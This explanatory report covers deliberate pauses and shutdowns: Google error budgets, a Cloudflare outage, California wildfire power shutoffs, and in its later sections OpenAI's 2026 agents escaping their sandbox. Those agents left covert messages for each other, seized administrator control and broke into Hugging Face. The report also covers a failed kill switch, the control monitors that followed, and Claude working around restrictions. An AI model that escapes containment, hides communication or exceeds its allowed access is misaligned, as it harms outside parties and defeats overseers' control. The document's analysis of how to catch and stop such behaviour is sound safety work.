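A deliberate pause may cost less than an accidental outage of the same length, because staff can choose a quiet hour, warn customers and prepare a fallback, and they may not have to repair any damage before restarting. But it may cost more if nobody has agreed what evidence would justify a restart, because the pause may then have no clear end. With an accidental outage, engineers usually know that it will end once they fix the fault.

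### How error budgets work

Most engineers treat some downtime as normal. An error budget is the amount of failure that a service's target allows. A 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Google's services rarely fail everywhere at once, so the company usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime. If a service receives a million requests in four weeks, the same target allows 1,000 of them to fail.

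Google uses error budgets to settle a recurring disagreement. Product developers want to release new features quickly, while the engineers who keep the service running want fewer changes because each one might break something. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy for an imaginary game, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes.

Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its error budget for the previous four weeks must halt all changes and releases, except fixes for security and top-priority problems, until the service is back within its target. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. The team must also investigate any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, or about eight minutes of complete downtime for a service with a 99.9% target.

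An overspent error budget is reason enough to delay the next release under a rule set in advance, so nobody has to show that the release would cause a failure. Google stresses that the rule works only if the engineers responsible for reliability have the authority to stop a launch.

A team under pressure can still weaken the rule. Google (2018) noted that one bad day could use up a month's budget, and that a month without releases "may not be acceptable". It advised teams in that position to at least cut releases drastically. Google also allows a team that is struggling to launch features to lower its reliability target. That may be sensible if users would not notice the difference, since higher reliability is expensive. But a team that lowers the target only because it is about to miss it is making the same kind of change as the Richmond refinery did when it lowered the alert thickness for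 its pipe.

The freeze applies only to new releases, and the existing version keeps running. This makes the rule much easier to accept than a pause, because customers lose only new features. An error budget may even discourage a pause. If a team stopped its service for an hour because of a safety warning and counted this as downtime, it would use 139% of the monthly budget for a 99.9% availability target and have to freeze its releases as well. A company could avoid this by exempting safety pauses in advance. Google made a similar exemption for one of its advertising sites, where scheduled maintenance did not count against the site's target.

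An error budget based on availability also doesn't measure harm done by a service that works quickly and reliably. In Google's example, an address book shows one user's private contacts to another. Every request may succeed, so none of the budget is used. Google's engineers conclude that it would be right to take the whole service down while they find the fault, but they would keep it running if profile pictures failed to load.

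### Google's planned outages

Very high reliability can make a future stop more harmful. Google's Chubby service helps the company's computers coordinate, for example by letting them agree on which one is in charge of a task. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams at Google began to build services that could not work without it. When it did fail, users noticed because those services failed too.

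Google's engineers responded by making sure that Chubby met its target without greatly exceeding it. If Chubby had not used up its allowed downtime in a quarter, they deliberately took it down. Teams that had come to depend on it then discovered the problem soon after creating it, and had to change their services to handle outages.

Each planned outage is in effect a small false stop. It causes some immediate disruption but makes every later stop less disruptive by forcing teams to build fallbacks. Engineers can also choose when it happens and be ready to end it, whereas an accidental failure might come at a worse time and after many more services have come to depend on the system. The same argument supports shutdown drills for AI services.

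Deliberate outages suit a service used mainly by other engineering teams in the same company, because those teams know the target and can change their own software. Such outages would be harder to justify if they affected patients or emergency workers who had no way to prepare. Google described the Chubby outages in the first edition of its handbook and has since published a completely rewritten edition, so its current practice may differ.

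### Cloudflare switches off a safeguard

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its web application firewall blocks incoming requests that look like attacks. On 2 July 2019, a faulty rule in this firewall overloaded Cloudflare's computers worldwide. Visitors to the websites saw an error page, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic.

Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, described the decision he faced as a senior engineer there:

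| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:42 | An engineer releases the new rule worldwide |
| 13:45 | The first alert reaches staff |
| 14:00 | Staff identify the filter as the cause |
| 14:02 | Someone proposes switching the filter off everywhere |
| 14:07 | Staff switch it off |
| 14:09 | Traffic returns to normal |
| 14:52 | Staff switch the repaired filter back on |

The outage lasted 27 minutes. Ending it left customers without the filter for 45 minutes, during which their websites were available again but more exposed to attack. Cloudflare's other protections kept working, and Graham-Cumming does not estimate how many attacks got through.

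Switching off the filter was probably right. It had caused the outage, and leaving it on would have kept many websites offline. Staff also restored it carefully, first testing the repair on a small part of the traffic in one city. But they had five minutes to weigh a certain and visible loss against an uncertain risk of attack, and most of that risk fell on customers who had no say in the decision. Staff at the London Metal Exchange made a similar choice when they switched off its price bands.

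Cloudflare's choice would have been easier if it could have undone the change quickly. A rollback would have kept the filter running, but it required staff to build the whole filter twice, which took too long. Staff also had trouble reaching the switch that turned the filter off. They could not log in to the control panel because the login system depended on the failed network. Some had lost access altogether under a security rule that disabled the accounts of people who seldom used the panel, and few had practised the emergency method of getting in.

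Some weeks earlier, engineers reworking the filter to use less computing power had accidentally removed a protection against rules that used too much, which contributed to the failure. Cloudflare also let staff release filter rules worldwide at once, without the gradual testing it required for other software, so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The faulty rule was released this way even though it was not urgent and was only on trial.

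Cloudflare then stopped all releases for the filter, restored the missing protection and inspected all 3,868 existing rules. It decided to introduce new rules gradually, except when responding to an active attack, and to create an emergency way to reach its control panel without depending on its own network. Recovery was still slow elsewhere in the company. In February 2026 an automated cleanup job mistakenly withdrew the internet routes to about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses, causing a six-hour disruption. Cloudflare promised to redesign how it rolls back such changes.

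## Cutting off electricity to prevent wildfires in California

California's electricity companies sometimes deliberately cut power to an area in dry, windy weather so that their lines cannot start a fire there. These public safety power shutoffs also stop traffic lights, water pumps, telephones and medical equipment.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

A utility can order a shutoff without anyone's permission, but the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), reviews the decision afterwards. CPUC's *Resolution Extending De-Energization Reasonableness, Notification, Mitigation and Reporting Requirements* (2018) requires the utility to show that it reasonably believed there was an "imminent and significant risk" that strong wind would topple lines onto very dry vegetation, or that vegetation would seriously damage the lines. The utility must also use other safety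 measures where it can, and send the CPUC a report within ten working days. The decision depends on wind, humidity, the moisture in vegetation and the firefighters available nearby. At Southern California Edison, an emergency management team has to authorise a shutoff.

The burden of proof is therefore on the company that wants to cut off power. *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs*, by CPUC judge DeAngelis (2021), recounts that the regulator rejected a shutoff plan from San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) in 2009 because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the harm to customers. The regulator wrote of "a strong presumption that power should remain on". During a shutoff, phone networks could start to fail after 4 to 12 hours, evacuation warnings might not arrive, and people might start fires with portable generators. This presumption is easier to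 defend than the demand for proof at Davis-Besse, because a shutoff leaves customers without electricity, whereas the reactor's owner bought electricity elsewhere when the reactor stopped.

### The shutoff PG&E cancelled

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, had no policy of cutting power to prevent fires before 2018. It adopted one after fires in 2017 killed 44 people and state investigators blamed its equipment for 17 of that year's fires. It made its first shutoff on 14 October 2018, cutting power to about 60,000 customers. According to Insurance Journal's *PG&E Decided Not to Cut Power as Winds Raged Before California Wildfire* (2018), customers complained angrily, and some filed claims for spoiled food and lost business. Before restoring power, crews found 18 places where wind had damaged equipment or left branches on the lines. Such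 damage helps show whether a shutoff was a false stop, although a live line would not have started a fire at every one of those places.

Three weeks later, forecasts for 8 November showed sustained winds of 20 to 30 mph, with gusts up to 45 mph. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that PG&E's criteria for cutting power were sustained winds of about 25 mph and gusts of about 45 mph. The company opened its emergency centre on 6 November and warned customers that it might cut their power. At about 1 pm on 8 November, when the wind was falling, it made the final decision to leave the power on. By then the Camp Fire had been burning for more than six hours. It killed more than 80 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

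PG&E reported that the weather never quite met its criteria for shutting off power. Greentech Media's *Why PG&E Didn't Cut the Power to Possibly Prevent California's Deadliest Wildfire* cites a 52 mph gust at a weather station near Paradise hours before the fire. Michael Wara, a Stanford energy researcher, argued that the threshold for a shutoff must be "lower than the actual level at which danger would occur".

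However, going ahead with the shutoff would almost certainly not have prevented the fire. The fire started at the Caribou-Palermo line, a 115,000-volt transmission line, and PG&E's programme excluded lines of that voltage or higher. The company explained in NBC Bay Area's *PG&E Safety Shutoff Plan Excludes Some Power Lines* that shutting them off could affect millions of people and make the grid unstable. These consequences are serious, but they vary from line to line. The CPUC had let each company choose which lines to include, and SDG&E did switch off transmission lines in windstorms. Because PG&E excluded the whole class, its programme would not have shut off this line however dangerous it became.

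### The blackouts of autumn 2019

A year later PG&E cut power on a much larger scale. The table counts each customer account, usually a household or business, once for every time it lost power.

| Period | Utility | Accounts cut off |
|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Southern California Edison | About 4,000 |
| December 2017 | SDG&E | About 14,650 |
| October 2018 | PG&E | About 60,000 |
| October–November 2019 | SDG&E | 28,098 |
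| October–November 2019 | Southern California Edison | 183,259 |
| October–November 2019 | PG&E | 1,942,549 |

PG&E's largest shutoff, from 26 to 29 October, covered 967,700 accounts in 30 counties. An earlier shutoff that month left an estimated 2 million people without power. Marybel Batjer, the regulator's president, said the scale of the earlier shutoff and the failures in carrying it out had created a situation that "should never be repeated" (CPUC (2019)).

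PG&E's website didn't work for most of one shutoff, and its outage maps were inaccurate. Across three shutoffs, PG&E gave no warning to roughly 50,000 customers, less than 3% of the accounts cut off, so they had no chance to prepare. It also failed to warn 1,100 customers registered as needing electricity for medical reasons. In May 2021, a CPUC judge set a penalty of $106 million for these failures. PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits at the governor's demand, which left $20 million to pay, mostly as further credits.

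That penalty was for how PG&E carried out the shutoffs. DeAngelis addressed the decision to cut power in a separate ruling, which the CPUC voted on in June 2021. TURN, a consumer group, had asked PG&E and SDG&E for their calculations and concluded that neither company had compared costs with benefits. DeAngelis found that all three utilities had largely failed to identify the harm a blackout could do or weigh it against the risk of fire. This failure "may have resulted in more PSPS [public safety power shutoff] events than necessary", but the ruling does not estimate how many.

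### Harm to people who need powered equipment

The late-2019 shutoffs affected 76,978 accounts with a registered medical need, again counting an account each time it was shut off. Many people with chronic lung disease use an oxygen concentrator, whose battery often lasts only three or four hours. The median shutoff in *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026) lasted 86 hours.

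The researchers examined about 6.7 million emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions for breathing problems in California from 2013 to 2019. They checked whether each patient's postal area had a shutoff that day, and compared that day with the same weekday in other weeks of the month. Comparing each patient only with themselves removes the effect of fixed differences such as age or smoking history. A severe shutoff, one affecting more than 593 customers in the area, raised the odds of a hospital visit for breathing problems by 6% (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%). The increase was larger for chronic lung disease. When a severe shutoff coincided with a moderate rise in wildfire smoke, the odds were 16% higher than when neither occurred. The team found no effect on heart or psychiatric cases.

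A 6% increase is small for one person but matters when a shutoff affects hundreds of thousands of homes. The estimate may be too low for people who lost power, because the researchers knew only which areas had shutoffs. It could also be too high, because they adjusted for temperature and smoke but not for wind, which can carry dust and pollen on the same days. The study does not count the fires that shutoffs prevented, so it cannot show whether a shutoff harmed health overall.

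### Liability without negligence

California's constitution requires compensation when the state takes or damages private property for public use. An owner who has not been paid can sue under a doctrine called inverse condemnation. Legal Planet's *California Wonders if it is Doing Wildfire Risk All Wrong* (2025) explains that California courts have extended this doctrine to investor-owned utilities. A utility whose power line starts a fire may therefore have to pay for the damaged property even if it was not negligent.

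PG&E estimated that its liability for the 2017 fires and the Camp Fire could exceed $30 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Its liability for shutoffs was much smaller. A customer sued for $2.5 billion on behalf of a class of people affected by the 2019 shutoffs, arguing that PG&E had needed them only because it had neglected its grid. The California Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Minutes* (2023) record that state law barred the suit because it would interfere with the CPUC's supervision. According to the legal publisher Justia, the plaintiff had not alleged that the shutoffs were unnecessary or broke the CPUC's rules, so the ruling may not protect a utility from every claim.

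The pause threshold shows how strongly this difference favours cutting power. PG&E estimated that shutoffs had cost it $13.8 million in sales in 2019. If the whole season's shutoffs were a single decision that would prevent a fire costing the company $10 billion, PG&E should cut power when the chance of such a fire exceeds about 0.14%, counting only lost sales. Adding a loss of $100 for each account cut off, the credit the governor demanded for each household, raises the total loss to about $208 million and the threshold to 2.1%, fifteen times as high. The $100 is only illustrative, since a blackout can cost a restaurant thousands of dollars and threaten the life of someone on a ventilator.

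PG&E could recover even the $13.8 million in lost revenue through customers' later bills. The 2021 ruling barred utilities from doing this for future shutoffs until they show that they properly weigh the harm to the public. The ruling probably has little effect on incentives, because lost sales in 2019 came to only about $7 for each account cut off.

### Did liability make PG&E stop too much?

The sequence of events fits the claim that liability moved PG&E from cutting power too little to cutting it too much, but it can't separate the effect of liability from that of new evidence about the danger. A destructive fire raises both the expected bill for damage and the estimated danger. PG&E had faced the same liability doctrine for years without cutting power, and the doctrine stayed the same while the bill grew. The 2017 fires also showed that its lines were more dangerous than PG&E had assumed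 in its earlier decisions, which alone would be a reason to cut power more often. SDG&E, under the same doctrine, also began shutoffs after power lines started fires in 2003 and 2007.

New rules may have contributed to the thirtyfold increase in accounts cut off. In its report on the October 2018 shutoff, PG&E (2018) wrote that recent fires and the CPUC's resolution had "altered the assessment" of when to cut power. The resolution confirmed that utilities had this authority, and a state law passed that September required them to include shutoffs in their fire plans. But the same rules also made shutoffs harder to justify and added reporting duties, so they do not easily explain such a large increase.

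Fire liability caused PG&E's bankruptcy, so the bankruptcy is not really a separate explanation. It probably made PG&E more cautious, because the company might not have survived another large loss. PG&E had also begun to include lines it had previously left on. Caribou-Palermo was on its list of lines that might lose power in November 2019 (PG&E, 2019). Switching off more lines can black out more customers even if the weather criteria stay the same. The weather also differed between the two autumns.

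Better forecasts explain less of the 2019 increase. SFBay reported that PG&E later adopted models that estimate the chance of a catastrophic fire and of trees falling on lines, after the federal judge overseeing its criminal probation urged it to consider such trees. More detailed models can lead to more blackouts. PG&E identified 5.3 million trees that might hit its lines, and the Rural County Representatives of California reported an estimate that counting them could increase shutoffs as much as threefold in some areas.

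Liability was therefore probably a major reason for the increase, though its share can't be measured from one company's history. The evidence that PG&E cut power too often is weaker. It probably made unnecessary cuts because it failed to weigh the harm they caused, but some of the cuts may have prevented fires worse than the blackouts. PG&E also missed at least one danger in October 2019, when the Kincade Fire began in its territory. The fire burned more than 77,000 acres, and the company later paid penalties over its ignition. PG&E may have been cutting off too many customers in some places while leaving dangerous equipment on in others.

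In April 2026, the California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* proposed ending inverse condemnation for fires that utilities cause. Utilities would then pay only if they were at fault, according to the law firm Nossaman. This would weaken the incentive to cut power, but perhaps not by much. Courts could still find a utility negligent for leaving the power on in dangerous wind, so a cautious one would cut it anyway.

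### Cutting off fewer people

A utility can also make shutoffs less harmful by installing switches that divide its circuits into smaller sections, which engineers call sectionalising. Suppose a circuit serves 4,000 customers, of whom only 400 live along the dangerous stretch. If a blackout costs each customer $100 and would prevent a $100 million fire, cutting power to the whole circuit is worthwhile when the chance of fire is above 0.4%. With a switch that isolates the 400, the threshold falls to 0.04%. Fewer customers lose power in each shutoff, but the utility now has reason to order shutoffs more often, and the same 400 customers lose power every time.

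PG&E's estimated lost sales from shutoffs fell 64%, from $13.8 million in 2019 to $4.9 million in 2020. Southern California Edison's fell 11%, while SDG&E's rose 60% from a low base. These figures depend on how long shutoffs last as well as how many customers they affect, and milder winds can reduce them as much as better switches can. Large shutoffs still happen. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, millions of people in Southern California were without power, many because of shutoffs, according to *Beneath the smoke*, a study of the fires' health effects.

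In 2018 the CPUC dropped a proposed requirement for utilities to supply backup generators or batteries to critical facilities, reasoning that most were required to have their own. Some critical water facilities lost power anyway in the 2019 shutoffs. Part of PG&E's penalty pays for portable batteries for disabled customers, but a battery that lasts a few hours will not cover a shutoff of several days. Advance notice lets people charge equipment or stay somewhere else, and it does little harm even if the company then cancels the shutoff. However, utilities cannot always give notice. In December 2017 Southern California Edison warned officials before a shutoff at Idyllwild but failed to warn customers.

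### The Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire of January 2025 killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed more than 9,400 homes and businesses. In August 2026, after an 18-month investigation, county fire officials concluded that sparks from an idle Southern California Edison transmission tower had started it. *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19* (Taxin and Weber, 2026) reported that electricity had jumped through the air at the tower, which stood on a ridge covered with dry vegetation. The company had already acknowledged that its equipment was probably involved. It blames other agencies for problems with the emergency response and nearby vegetation, and faces hundreds of lawsuits.

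The tower was dangerous even though it was out of use, like the idle distillation column at First Chemical. A live line can induce a current in an idle one beside it, so a utility may also have to ground or remove old lines to make them safe. In the CPUC settlement over the Kincade Fire, PG&E had to pay $85 million of the cost of removing abandoned transmission equipment and could not pass that amount on to its customers.

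## OpenAI's halt of research workloads in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. About six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff had noticed agents getting around their restrictions. They had several chances to stop the agents but did not begin until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. OpenAI then halted much of its research on advanced models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety.

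### Warnings in May and June

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. For many of these tasks, OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. But some agents left messages for others on a shared internal service, and by 26 May they had also found a way onto the internet.

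An internal team saw some of this in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the message board or what it implied. The information had not reached the people who could act on it, as on the night shift at the London Metal Exchange.

Stopping the training runs in May would have delayed some research, but it might have kept the danger from growing. During one run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in, unauthorised messages between agents became more common, as did attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the agents' tools. Training rewarded some of this probing, and OpenAI thinks that may have made the model more likely to behave the same way in July.

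On 27 June a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They saw agents using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two months later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted that decision.

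OpenAI's technical report of 26 August records this advice but not the reasons for it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, criticizes the report for including none of the employees' reasoning. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so staff may have found it easy to attribute the alert to the test.

Stopping one run would probably have cost much less than what followed. Suppose, for illustration, that a day's halt to investigate would have cost $100,000. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI's later investigation had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. If a halt would have avoided only that expense, the pause threshold was between 0.7% and 2.5%. Including the harm to Hugging Face and the research delays that followed would lower it further. Even if the halt had cost ten times as much, the threshold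 would have been at most 25%.

### The July outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the shared service. The next day, responders found an account that agents had created and other changes showing that they had gained administrator control. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed a shared password and blocked the route the agents had used. They resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route.

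Pausing at this point would probably have disrupted OpenAI's work the least, because the evaluations had already stopped and keeping them off would only have added to the delay. OpenAI also had more evidence than in June, because agents had taken control of a service they were supposed to use only for installing software.

OpenAI's staff treated the incident mainly as a security fault. They closed the hole without establishing why agents had looked for it or whether the agents would look for another. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake in 2011, when it repaired one faulty system without asking whether others could fail in the same way. Restarting after a repair is normal for ordinary software, and nobody at OpenAI knew about the flaws the agents would use next. But the company could have tested the rebuilt service against its own models before resuming the evaluations, as it did before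 a later restart in October.

OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to a quicker response.

### Ten days to stop one family of models

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company the next day to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, and staff began stopping ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) called the week OpenAI took to discover its agents' role one of the most startling findings.

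The company then widened the halt in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Active ExploitGym runs, then any use of the evaluation |
| 20 July | Outbound network access for research work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers |
| 23 July | All known work with the family of research models behind the break-in |
| 25 July | All training and inference with the main model and models derived from it |
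| 29 July | One more version from the same family, which staff had only just identified |

Some of this delay was reasonable, since staff did not know on 19 July how far the problem went. But the version found on 29 July suggests that they had no quick way to list everything running a particular model. OpenAI has since begun building tools that let responders halt evaluations by type of agent, task or workload. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the safeguards OpenAI described in November.

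### What remained paused during the summer

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference with its most advanced models on its research computers wherever a model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August, it also found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had performed so well in tests that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A model with such capabilities can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Company policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

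The burden of proof was on those who wanted to continue, so being unable to rule out that Astra was dangerous was enough reason to halt the workloads. Later evidence supported this caution. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that two models released under the Astra name could break into its hardest simulated company network unaided, with their safeguards switched off.

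OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out what the company had paused and what it required before work could resume:

| Paused work | How long | Evidence needed to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on research computers with code execution or internet tools | From about 20 July. A limited form of code execution returned fairly quickly, but some work was still paused on 26 August | A separate check that each workload met the new isolation and monitoring rules |
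| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, ending by 18 August | Stronger security, simulated attacks on the research environment and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs showing that the model behaved as intended and the safeguards worked |

OpenAI moved safety research to the more secure environments first. This reduced one drawback of the pause, since a blanket halt would also have delayed the work needed to end it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting on 18 August.

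It is unclear how much the break-in contributed to the pause. The company told reporters that the new measures were not a direct reaction to it, and the concern about Astra would have justified some of them anyway. The break-in may have made managers more willing to accept the delay.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) as it produces an answer. The detectors refer suspicious activity to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.

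If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so they do not have to estimate how likely a disaster is before stopping a run.

The rule would probably have changed the 27 June decision if the system had given that alert its highest level. The alert was not a false positive, since agents really were scanning the network. Staff could have continued only by stretching the term to cover real but harmless activity, which a team under pressure might be tempted to do.

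Agents can do a great deal in half an hour, even though it is short compared with the months of argument over Davis-Besse. On 26 June they got administrator access to the shared service at 20:15 and created their own administrator account 13 minutes later. If an alert takes 30 minutes to issue and responders take their full 30 minutes, the agents have an hour. OpenAI was therefore also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

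OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, leaving ample time to pause. The calculation may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because engineers had already used what they learned from the incident to make it better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A model's written reasoning also does not always accurately describe its aims, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged.

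Frequent false stops could also lead staff to set a higher bar for top-level alerts.

### The shutdown that failed in September

On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed. Staff had to end the run manually, about two and a half hours later.

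If this was a top-level alert, the run lasted about two hours longer than the 30-minute rule allowed. Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the break-in, but the company still could not rely on the stop to work. People may also be slower to intervene when they believe an automatic stop has already worked. A system that checked whether the run had ended would reduce that risk.

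OpenAI responded with a broader pause than the one in August. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start again with a new one, losing at least part of the work already done.

That model was for internal research, so OpenAI could give it up and still release others. Chief executive Sam Altman had said in August that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the first pause would affect later ones. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the later of the two models that the UK institute tested. Customers could therefore see regular releases while OpenAI held back research for future models.

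### Who approves a restart

In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on which behaviours require a response, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause a run, isolate systems, and restart or restore them. At Richmond, every worker had the authority to stop work, but nobody formally used it. Naming the decision-maker in advance should make it harder for each team to assume that another will act.

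Restarts need separate rules because the people who repair a system may not be the best judges of whether it is safe. The evaluations resumed on 7 July after security staff had fixed the faults they knew about, although they did not understand what the agents had been doing. Also requiring approval from staff who study model behaviour might have brought the May observations to light.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, with a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability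 can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, about four weeks after it announced the pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had barred internet access during this training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new environment by looking for ways to escape from virtual computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be separate.

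This was much better evidence than OpenAI had when it restarted in July. The attacks targeted the same kinds of failure that had led to the break-in and could reveal faults nobody had thought to look for. But passing the test shows only that these models did not find a way out in the time available, and a more capable model might find one.

OpenAI also set its own conditions for restarting. An internal group of safety leaders advises management on whether safeguards are adequate, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. By contrast, to restart Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy had to convince a public regulator, which had no financial interest in the plant reopening early.

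### What the pauses cost

The cost OpenAI has described is mostly delay and engineering work. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The estimate of $4 million to $15 million covers only the computing used to investigate the break-in, not staff time, idle research or the security improvements.

The new monitoring is a continuing expense. It adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference that OpenAI monitors, which is a smaller share of the company's total computing. For example, if monitored inference made up a quarter of the total, monitoring would add 5%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers and had not disclosed how much of its computing the system covered.

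Monitoring can also cause delay. Suppose a research job consists entirely of monitored inference and would normally take ten weeks. If OpenAI has no spare chips, a 20% overhead adds two weeks, as much delay as the August pause, and it does so for every such job. Monitoring may still be worthwhile if earlier alerts let staff stop one run instead of halting research across the company.

Other companies bore part of the cost of OpenAI's late stop. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's CEO, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build defences. The figure does not measure the damage, because he was asking for a wider remedy. But the break-in was an external cost that OpenAI's staff had little financial reason to consider when they let the June run continue.

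OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect customers' data or how its products worked, and it kept those products running throughout the research pauses. Its decisions therefore reveal little about whether it would interrupt a paid service. They do show that companies can fail to stop for reasons other than the prospect of lost sales, because no sales were at stake on 27 June and 7 July.

### Anthropic's suspension and other companies' positions

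In October 2026, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, took the narrower step of suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic suspended access even though it judged the impact of these actions to be minimal.

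Removing one dangerous tool usually disrupts less work than a full halt, because evaluations that do not need the live internet can continue. It protects the public only if the isolation holds. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be offline in July, so a company that relies on removing a tool still needs a way to stop the run.

Anthropic had resisted a wider pause two months earlier, in August. It said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It based this position on a 186-page risk report. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, since a company with better controls has less need to stop. But OpenAI had also tested its sandbox before July and believed it was secure.

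In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and Altman backed him. Pachocki had already argued for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. A company that pauses alone is delayed while its rivals continue, so a joint slowdown would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. It may also create legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and TechSpot linked Altman's support for Amodei to an antitrust lawsuit.

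### Criticism and the California lawsuit

Critics disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI's caution would last. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the policy would hold under commercial pressure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that a company should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, without setting the length of the delay in advance. By that measure, the October restart is more persuasive than the two-week pause, because OpenAI had announced in September which tests it had to complete before restarting.

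Delangue was more critical of what happened before the break-in. He told Fortune that closely watching agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered most dangerous, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the evaluations from which the agents escaped.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The warnings in May and June support the state's argument that OpenAI could have foreseen an escape. OpenAI can respond that agents used previously unknown flaws and that staff had repaired the known flaw before restarting.

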